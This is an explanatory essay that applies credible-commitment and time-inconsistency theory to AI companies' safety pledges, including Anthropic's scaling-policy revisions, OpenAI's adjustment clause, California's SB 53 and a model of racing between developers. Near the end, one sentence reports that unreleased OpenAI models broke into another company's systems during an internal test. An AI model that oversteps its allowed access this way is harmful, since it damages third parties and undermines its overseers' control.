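# Credible commitment and time inconsistency in AI pledges

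## Why sincere threats and promises can fail

A threat or promise is credible if its maker will want, or be forced, to carry it out when the time comes. The theory of credible commitment, developed in economics and the study of international conflict, deals with bargains in which one side has to act first and rely on what the other will do later. Wage negotiators and central banks have long faced this problem, and companies and governments now face it when they make pledges about how they will develop AI.

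In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner may sincerely promise silence, but once free will have good reason to inform, and both of them know this beforehand. The kidnapper therefore cannot safely release the prisoner, although both would prefer a release followed by silence. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to an act that would invite blackmail or, if there is none to confess, commit one in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then believe the promise, because the prisoner would risk exposure by informing.

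### Threats, promises and the value of losing an option

Schelling defines a promise as a commitment to the other party in a bargain, needed whenever the bargain leaves someone an incentive to cheat. He defines a threat as a declaration that one will do something harmful to both sides if the other side misbehaves. A threat is distinctive because the person making it has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after. For example, a country that threatens massive retaliation against a small encroachment is making a threat in this sense, because retaliation would hurt the country too. A shop that announces it will match a rival's price cut is not making a threat if matching would be profitable, because it is only describing what it already has an incentive to do.

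Threats and promises can both fail because of when they must be carried out. A threat has to be carried out only after it has failed to deter, when punishment no longer serves its purpose, and a promise often has to be kept after its maker has already received the benefit.

The remedy is to give something up in advance. Schelling points out that the legal "right" to be sued allows corporations to borrow money and sign contracts, since nobody would lend to a company that no court could compel to repay. The same reasoning applies to hard bargaining. Suppose a buyer values a house at $20,000, the seller knows it, and the buyer wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if the price goes any higher. A higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000, so the seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. An extra option can hurt its owner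 in a bargain because other people act on the expectation that the owner will use it, whereas someone making a decision that involves nobody else can ignore it.

### Testing a threat by working backwards

A small game shows how to check whether a threat is credible. An incumbent firm has a market to itself, and an entrant is deciding whether to join. If the entrant stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 10. If it enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives each firm 4, or fight a price war, which gives the entrant −2 and the incumbent 1. These numbers, called payoffs, stand for everything the players care about. A game tree draws the decisions as branches in order, starting with the entrant's choice, followed by the incumbent's if the entrant enters. A table shows the same payoffs, with the entrant's listed first, but not the order of the decisions.

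| | Incumbent would share | Incumbent would fight |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Entrant enters | 4, 4 | −2, 1 |

A strategy is a complete plan, including what a player would do in situations that never arise. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone. In one equilibrium, the entrant enters and the incumbent shares. In another, the entrant stays out because the incumbent plans to fight. Neither gains by switching alone, because the entrant would lose 2 by entering and the incumbent earns 10 whatever it plans, as long as the entrant stays out.

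The second equilibrium depends on a threat that the incumbent would not carry out. We can see this by backward induction, solving the game from its last decision to its first. Once the entrant is in, the incumbent gets 4 from sharing and 1 from fighting, so it shares. The entrant can foresee this, so it enters. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, analyses a game with the same structure and observes that letting the incumbent announce its intention to fight would change nothing, because the entrant would ignore the announcement.

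The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced a test in 1965 to exclude equilibria of this sort, and in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) he renamed the concept "subgame perfect". A subgame is the part of a game that follows from some decision point. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no player gains by departing from the plan at any point, including points that play never reaches. The equilibrium in which the entrant stays out because the incumbent would fight fails this test, because the incumbent would gain by not fighting once entry had happened. Selten also noted that one cannot detect this fault from a table of payoffs, since the table does not record who moves when.

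Now suppose the incumbent agrees, before the entrant decides, to pay a penalty of 5 if it ever shares the market. Sharing is then worth −1 to the incumbent and fighting is still worth 1, so it would fight if the entrant came in. The entrant therefore stays out, and the incumbent earns 10 instead of 4 without ever paying the penalty. Any penalty above 3 would work, provided the entrant knows about it before deciding and the incumbent cannot escape it.

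### The same problem without an opponent

The incumbent and the entrant want different things, but Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government can face the same difficulty when it wants only what is best for its citizens. They called this the inconsistency of optimal plans, and economists now call it time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but no longer best for its maker when the time comes to act, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

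Their simplest case has two periods. The government sets a policy p₁ in the first and p₂ in the second, and citizens make decisions x₁ and x₂. Social welfare, S, depends on all four. Citizens look ahead, so their first decision depends on both policies, x₁ = X₁(p₁, p₂), and their second depends on everything before it as well as on current policy, x₂ = X₂(x₁, p₁, p₂). When the second period arrives, x₁ lies in the past. A government that chooses p₂ at that moment adjusts it until a small further change brings no improvement:

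∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂p₂) = 0

The first term is the direct effect of the policy on welfare, and the second is its effect through what citizens do in the same period. A government that could fix p₂ at the outset would use a longer condition:

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂p₂) + (∂X₁/∂p₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The later policymaker drops the last term. Its first factor, ∂X₁/∂p₂, measures how much the expected later policy changes citizens' earlier choices, and the square bracket measures how those changes affect welfare. Dropping the term is reasonable in the second period, because no decision made then can change x₁. But citizens could predict in the first period that the policymaker would drop it, and they chose x₁ accordingly. The two conditions are the same only if expectations of the later policy don't affect earlier choices, or if changes in those choices don't affect welfare.

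In Kydland and Prescott's example, suppose it would be best if nobody built on a flood plain, but once houses stand there, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. The government announces that it will never build any. People who expect it to act sensibly when the time comes do not believe the announcement, so they build houses, and the government then builds the levees. If they had believed it, the land would have stayed empty and the government would never have had to refuse anybody protection. A law against building there would also have kept the land empty.

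The mechanism in the flood-plain example may also be at work in Jakarta, where floods are worsening. *Sea Level Rise and Urban Adaptation in Jakarta* (Hsiao, 2023) models how developers and residents respond to a proposed sea wall. In the model, government intervention weakens the incentive to leave the coast and migration inland stays low even over the long run, though incentives for moving inland reduce this effect.

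### A worked case: inflation

Kydland and Prescott also applied the argument to inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, later put it in a form that takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, on the basis of the inflation they expect. If inflation turns out higher, real wages fall, firms hire more people and unemployment drops. Surprise inflation therefore brings a benefit, while inflation itself has a cost that grows faster as it rises. Write π for actual inflation and πᵉ for the inflation people expect. With illustrative numbers, the policymaker wants to make this loss as small as possible:

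loss = ½π² − 4(π − πᵉ)

Once people have formed their expectations, πᵉ is fixed. An extra unit of inflation then adds π to the loss and 4 to the benefit, so the policymaker raises inflation until it reaches 4. People can do this calculation too, so they expect 4. Inflation of 4 then surprises nobody, and it causes the loss without the benefit.

| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
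|---|---|---|---|
| A binding rule of zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No rule (discretion) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Breaking a rule that people believed | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| Holding inflation at zero when people expect 4 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

A negative loss is a gain, so the policymaker does best by breaking a rule the public believes, which is why people will not believe a rule that the policymaker is free to break. The last row covers a policymaker who sincerely intends to deliver zero inflation but cannot convince the public. That policymaker suffers a loss of 16 by keeping the promise and 8 by giving in.

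Sincere threats and promises can fail without anyone making a mistake or lying. Kydland and Prescott wrote that the reason to deny policymakers discretion is not that they are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, identifies two conditions that are enough to create the problem, even when a benevolent government serves identical households: expectations about future policy must influence what people do now, and each person's actions must affect others. Stokey adds that the harmony of interests in such models is partly an illusion, because households have similar aims but don't act as a team. In the flood plain example, each builder gains from protection that everybody pays for.

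It is less certain how much of history the theory explains. According to the Nobel committee's background paper, *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the theory explains why inflation stayed high in the 1970s while governments kept promising to end it. Stokey suspects that incompetence and pressure from interest groups caused many of the biggest policy blunders. Both explanations can be true, and rules that are hard to change offer some protection in either case.

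### Commitment devices and how they fail

A commitment device is anything that removes the option of breaking a promise or attaches a penalty to breaking it. The most direct kind removes the option, as when an army burns the bridge behind it, or when two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes destroy whatever made it useful. Often the device only makes the option very hard to take. Lecture notes entitled *Credible Commitments* give the example of American troops in Europe during the Cold War. A Soviet invasion would have killed so many of them that the United States could hardly have stayed out. Such devices fail if the other side does not learn of them before it acts. They are also dangerous when two parties use them at once. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter and each sign a binding final offer before the other's arrives. There is no sale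 because the offers are incompatible.

Contracts make a breach expensive by involving a court. This works only if the court has jurisdiction, the promisor has enough assets to pay damages, and outsiders can observe the promisor's conduct. The parties can also agree to cancel the contract. In Schelling's house sale, the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The entry game has the same problem. After entry, the incumbent would gain 3 by sharing instead of fighting if it could avoid the penalty. Whoever is due to receive the penalty gets nothing if the incumbent fights, so they would accept any payment to waive it. An entrant who foresees that deal will enter.

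Delegation gives the decision to someone with different instructions or incentives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than its customer can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases. In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example above, a banker who weighs inflation twice as heavily as the public does would choose inflation of 2, and the public's loss would fall from 8 to 2. The Nobel committee's paper reports supporting evidence, both across countries and over time, that independent central banks were associated with lower inflation and no higher average unemployment.

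Delegation lasts only as long as the person who delegated the power cannot take it back. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court allowed Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook to stay in office while litigation continued over President Trump's attempt to fire her, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court rejects Trump's attempt to fire Fed's Lisa Cook*. Rugaber (2026), in *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means*, noted that the court recognised that the Federal Reserve has some independence but did not define how much.

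Reputation works when the maker of a promise expects to need people's trust again. Barro and Gordon compare what a central bank gains by cheating with what it loses afterwards. Breaking a zero-inflation rule that the public believes improves the result by 8 in the current period. They assume that the public then expects the discretionary outcome for one period, which worsens the result by 8 in the next period. Because people value a later loss less than an immediate gain, this punishment is too small to make a promise of zero inflation credible. A looser promise can be credible because the bank gains less by breaking it. If the bank counts a loss next period at a fraction q of a loss today, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is 4(1 − q)/(1 + q). That is about 0.2 when q is 0.9, and 1.3 when q is 0.5.

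This mechanism breaks down if everybody knows when the relationship will end. No punishment can follow a breach in the last period, so the promise fails there, which leaves nothing to protect in the period before, and so on back to the start. Reputation also depends on what others can see. Stokey compares a central bank that fixes its exchange rate with one that targets the growth of the money supply. The public notices any departure from the fixed rate at once, but has to guess at departures from the money target from inflation, which also moves for other reasons. A newcomer also has no reputation to lose, and *"Rules Rather Than Discretion" After Twenty Five Years* notes in its abstract that the literature says "remarkably little" about how central bankers first build credibility. Schelling suggests starting small. Two people who each agree to give a million dollars to charity if the other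 does may both hold back, but if they split the sum into many small payments, neither ever risks more than one payment.

The last device is to stake something of value. Hostages once served this purpose, and the buyer's $5,000 bet does too. Rasmusen gives the less obvious example of a weak lawsuit whose expected award is less than the cost of a trial. The defendant can refuse to settle, knowing that the plaintiff will drop the case. But if the plaintiff has already paid the lawyer a nonrefundable fee, going to trial costs nothing more, and the threat to do so becomes credible. A stake fails when it is worth less than the gain from breaking the promise. That gain can grow after the stake is set, for instance if the balance of power between the parties shifts.

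### The cost of binding oneself

The main objection to all these devices is that they take away the ability to respond to new information. In its paper, the Nobel committee concedes that a simple rule, such as a fixed exchange rate, can be worse than no rule if it prevents a government from reacting to a severe shock. The usual reply is that a rule can contain conditions. Kydland and Prescott noted in a footnote that the plan can specify what the policymaker will do in each observable circumstance.

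Barro and Gordon's model can be used to compare discretion, a fixed rule and a conditional rule. Suppose that the benefit of surprise inflation, so far always 4, is now either 2 or 6 with equal probability, and that the policymaker learns which after the public has formed its expectations. The average loss is 6 under discretion and 0 under a fixed rule of zero inflation. The best conditional rule sets inflation at +2 when the benefit is high and −2 when it is low, so people still expect zero on average, and the average loss is −2. Flexibility matters more as the shocks get larger. The variance of the benefit here is 4. If it rose above 16, discretion would beat the fixed rule, as the objection predicts, but the conditional rule would still beat both.

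Conditional rules are hard to write because nobody can list every circumstance in advance, and a condition that calls for judgement gives the promisor a way to avoid keeping the promise. Schelling advised anyone making a threat to leave as little room for discretion as possible, because the other side will notice the loopholes. Conditional rules also need enforcing. In the example, the policymaker has to accept falling prices and a loss of 6 whenever the benefit is low, and will be tempted not to.

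Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that the public would notice any departure from them, and proposed that legislated changes take effect only after two years. They also thought institutions could make rules slow to change except in emergencies. A promise with such an exception stays credible only if whoever made it cannot declare an emergency alone.

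## How to judge whether an AI company will keep a safety pledge

Anyone can test a company's safety pledge in advance by working backwards from the day the company would have to act on it. The procedure has six steps.

1. Write down the promised act and the event that triggers it, including any exceptions in the footnotes. A promise to delay a model until its safeguards meet a published standard passes this step, and a promise to take safety seriously does not.
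2. Find out who decides that the trigger has occurred. A company that judges its own trigger can avoid a breach by deciding that nothing has happened yet.
3. Estimate what the company would gain and lose by keeping the pledge on that day. Its position on the day of the announcement matters much less, because promising is usually cheap.
4. Find out who can amend the text, how quickly, and whether anybody outside the company has to agree.
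5. Add up what a breach would cost in lost trust, departing staff and legal penalties, allowing for the chance that nobody notices.
6. If the company has already changed its mind, ask why. New information can justify a change. Giving in to a temptation that anyone could have foreseen at the start is time inconsistency, and the same temptation will probably undo the next pledge too.

### A worked example

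Suppose a company has promised to pause development if one of its models proves dangerous, and one does. If it pauses while its competitors continue, it loses business worth 10 and gains safety it values at 3, which leaves it 7 worse off. If it breaks the pledge, it suffers harm to its reputation that it values at 4. The company breaks the pledge because doing so leaves it 3 better off than pausing would.

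A company keeps a pledge if the cost of the promised act, minus the value it places on the result, is less than the expected penalty for a breach. If pausing development costs a company 6 and it values the result at 3, an expected penalty of 3 removes the gain from breaking the pledge, and anything higher makes keeping it the better choice. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, so if a regulator would catch one breach in four, the fine would have to be 12. If rivals pause as well, the company loses fewer customers to them and the cost of pausing falls to 2. The company then gains 1 by keeping the pledge, so no penalty is needed.

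The company may also be able to amend the pledge shortly before having to keep it. Suppose it loses only 1 in reputation by doing so, since it can explain its decision and has technically broken nothing.

| | Keep the pledge | Break it | Amend it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing alone, no penalty | −7 | −4 | −1 |
| Pausing alone, expected penalty of 3 | −7 | −7 | −1 |
| Rivals pause too, no penalty | 1 | −4 | −1 |

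A penalty for breaking the promise has no effect here if the company can rewrite the promise first. The company may still have been sincere when it made the promise. If it expected to lose 5 from a pause at that time, keeping the promise would have meant a net loss of 2, compared with a loss of 4 for breaking it. The promise stopped being credible when competition doubled the loss from a pause.

### What Anthropic promised

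Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

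Both versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had exceptions. A footnote in version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. Version 2.0, from October 2024, had a wider exception. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its requirements, it promised to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

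Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the pledge to pause unilaterally on 24 February 2026. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen. It also described the earlier policy as applying whatever other developers did, but left out the 2024 exception.

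Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Appendix A adds conditional pledges for three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's pledge |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
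| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

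The appendix contains no promise to delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards. Pausing is hardest in that case, and the worked example predicts a breach. Anthropic has therefore kept the promise only where keeping it is relatively easy, which makes the remaining pledge more credible but narrower.

Later versions have not restored the pause. The current one, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic states that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the appendix. Considering a pause is not a promised act, so the statement fails the first step of the test.

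### Who decides that the trigger has occurred

Both promises to delay depend on whether a model is "highly capable", which depends on a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic has defined this threshold in three ways in 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set it at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, version 3.1 (2026) replaced this with two alternative conditions. The threshold was met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observed or expected that AI capabilities would improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and automation was a plausible cause.

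In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools kept progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate stayed constant or slowed. Its reason was that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and here the trend might continue without accelerating. The argument is reasonable, but the revision also made the threshold harder to reach as the company was approaching it.

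Outsiders can only partly check the judgement. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that had seen extensive private data, agreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

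Anthropic then declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, not on its existing models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend. But as Zinner points out, the public cannot examine the forecasts behind the decision.

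Under the policy, the declaration calls for better records of AI development inside the company, ambitious security research, systematic tests of how its models behave, and published risk reports with external review. It calls for a pause only if one of the situations in Appendix A also applies. Anthropic also decides whether one does, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

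### What a pause would cost, and who can change the text

Anthropic's statements suggest that a long pause would badly hurt its competitive position. At the end of November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay is evidence that Anthropic will give up some time for safety without a rule that compels it. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a pause long enough to lose the lead. Because the race is so close, it is also hard to see how Anthropic could now have the clear lead that would trigger its first promise to delay.

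Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic now also has public shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets its stock market prospectus to mean that the business will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. If so, pausing that work would threaten the company's main plan for making money.

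The amendment procedure offers limited protection against such pressure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log the differences. It does not have to give notice, let alone observe the two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott proposed. The trust cannot veto an amendment, and according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust anyway.

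Anthropic has amended the policy eight times, including five times in 2026. Some amendments strengthened it. Version 3.2, for example, gave the trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of the company's risk reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a model is safe enough to develop or deploy. They need explicit approval from the board and the trust only if a major part of their case is that other companies' models already create much of the risk.

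### New information or a foreseeable temptation

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change in its announcement of version 3.0, and some pass the last step of the test better than others. One was that the science of testing models had turned out less conclusive than expected. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not establish that it was high. This counts as new information. Another was that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that turn was at least uncertain in 2023.

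The remaining reason was that one company could hardly meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic acknowledges that it foresaw this in 2023 and hoped governments would have stepped in by the time the requirements applied. Competitive pressure was also foreseeable, as the 2024 exception shows. The revision was therefore partly a response to evidence and partly a case of time inconsistency.

Anthropic's record before the revision fits this reading. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards of its third safety level, as the policy required, and it later wrote that it had done so at reasonable cost. That month it also narrowed the security standard for that level so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. Anthropic (2026) lists its earlier lapses on its page of policy updates. They were small,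 and included a round of tests completed three days late. The company mostly kept its promises while they were manageable, which is weak evidence about what it would have done if they had been much harder to keep.

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the idea behind such policies in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment has the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguards Y in place, and will delay if we do not". Karnofsky accepted that these commitments might need escape clauses for cases in which competitors press ahead without similar protections. He has defended version 3.0 by arguing that if crossing a threshold obliges a company to stop, its staff have an incentive to judge that the model falls just below it, which corrupts the assessments the policy depends on.

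The events of November 2026 are consistent with this argument, since Anthropic declared a threshold met once doing so no longer risked triggering a unilateral pause. They don't prove it, because the declaration appeared in a document for investors, and securities law gave the company a separate reason to be candid.

A promise still commits its maker to some degree even if the maker can rewrite it, because amending it publicly has a downside for the company. Without that downside, Anthropic might have dropped the pause sooner. Critics of the revision therefore go too far when they say such a promise commits the maker to nothing. Even nonbinding public goals can have an effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met one such goal, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. But the critics are right about the people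 who relied on the original pledge. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. Like the citizens in Kydland and Prescott's model, anyone who joined because of the pause clause had already made that choice when the company removed it.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 explicitly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and satisfy itself that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

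OpenAI's trigger is narrower than the one in Anthropic's 2024 exception, because a rival must have released a system, not merely be close to building one. The public can usually observe a release, so a false claim about the trigger is easier to detect. OpenAI still decides for itself whether the system is high-risk, whether it has comparable safeguards and whether the conditions for an adjustment hold. If several companies have such a clause, a single careless release could allow all of them to lower their safeguards without breaking their pledges.

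### How companies kept an earlier set of promises

The promises that leading AI companies made to the White House in 2023 offer some evidence of whether companies keep such pledges. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a trained model. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

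These figures measure public disclosure, not conduct. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it scores zero, though it may have good security reasons for not publishing. A high score is also limited evidence, because it depends on what the company chose to publish. The study does show that outsiders could not have told whether companies were keeping many of these commitments. Where disclosure was poor, breaking a commitment would therefore have done little damage to a company's reputation.

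### What California law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, attaches a legal penalty to some of these promises. It requires large developers of the most advanced models, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. A company that breaks its own framework, or makes materially false statements about complying with it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of its revenue. The damage to its reputation from being found to have broken the law would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

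The company chooses most of what the framework contains. SB 53 requires it to describe its thresholds and safeguards, but does not prescribe a particular threshold or require a promise to pause. The company may also amend the framework without anyone's permission, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore deters companies from breaking a promise much more than from rewriting one, though having to explain the change publicly somewhat discourages rewriting too.

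SB 53 doesn't automatically cover every promise a company publishes. Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. To find out whether California can enforce a particular Anthropic promise, a reader has to check whether it also appears in the compliance framework.

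## How competing companies can make a promise to slow down hold

As the worked example above showed, a company that would break a promise to pause if its rivals kept going may keep it if they pause too, even with no penalty for breaking it. Competitors deal with each other repeatedly, so each can watch the others and respond to a breach. If a breach would start a race that all of them fear, a promise to slow down can hold without outside enforcement.

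Earlier work relied on sanctions to enforce pledges. In *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022), Han, Lenaerts, Santos and Pereira modelled a race in which developers could pledge to act safely and accept punishment if they broke the pledge. In the model, these pledges benefited society when other developers or an institution punished violators, whereas punishing all risk-taking could stifle useful innovation. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh instead ask when two profit-maximising companies will restrain themselves with no one to fine them.

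### Two companies and a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past development. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Two companies whose capabilities equal the threshold are pacing if both develop at speed g.

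A disaster is possible only while at least one company is above the threshold. It can then happen at any time, and the hazard is the rate at which it is likely to arrive. A disaster ends both companies' profits for good. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because the existing models stay above the threshold until safety work catches up.

Before any disaster, a company earns profits of e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

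### When companies race and when they pace

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability exceeds the threshold. A company in the lead can avoid the hazard by slowing from 1 to g, which costs it (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival also slows, each company loses only (1 − g)(α − β). These two costs divide the model into three regions.

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
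- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not, because a leader would slow down even against a rival that never did.

With α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. When both companies pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5, so each company is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times its current profit. When both race, their profits grow at 1 but may end at any time, so each company is worth 1/(2 + λ) times its current profit.

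| Hazard | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.286 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.3, a company can secure at least 0.435 by racing, whatever its rival does, so no threat by the rival can make permanent pacing worthwhile. At 0.9, both companies would prefer that they both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a risk that rises gradually and is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.9. A company with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, then resumes racing because the rival never slowed. It earns 0.340, less than the 0.345 it would earn by racing throughout.

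Faster safety work makes restraint easier. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the boundaries would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing would become possible at a hazard of 0.3.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

These results assume that each company sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, companies develop models internally before releasing them, so the other parties discover a breach only after a delay, called the monitoring lag. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. The rival learns about the model only at deployment, which is also when the model begins to earn profits and create risk.

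Suppose both companies pace until one observes a breach, after which they race forever. A company that secretly races from the start then receives the following payoff, counted from the moment its faster progress reaches the market:

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds

The first integral covers the period in which the rival is still pacing. The second covers the race that follows, and the factor in front of it reflects the lead of (1 − g)L that the company built up in secret. With a hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, the formula becomes:

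B(L) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L) ≈ 0.417 − 0.072e^(−2.4L)

With no lag, cheating is worth 0.345, the same as open racing. Its value rises towards 0.417 as the lag grows, and it equals the 0.400 from pacing when L is about 0.61. That figure is a calculation from Fudenberg and Koh's formula and does not appear in their paper. The same calculation for other hazards gives these limits:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
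|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | No limit |

The less danger the companies see in racing, the sooner they need to detect a breach. The time units do not correspond to months or years. If one unit were a year, a hazard of 0.9 would mean a 59% chance of disaster within a year of racing, and the companies would value next year's profits at only 5% of today's. The numbers illustrate how the detection lag matters, but a regulator cannot use them to decide how often to inspect.

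The lag in the model also differs from a real one in two ways. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which makes secret development more tempting than the formula implies. But unreleased models can already do harm, so a company that takes this danger seriously has less reason to cheat. Several unreleased OpenAI models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test this summer.

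### Whether the threat to race is believable

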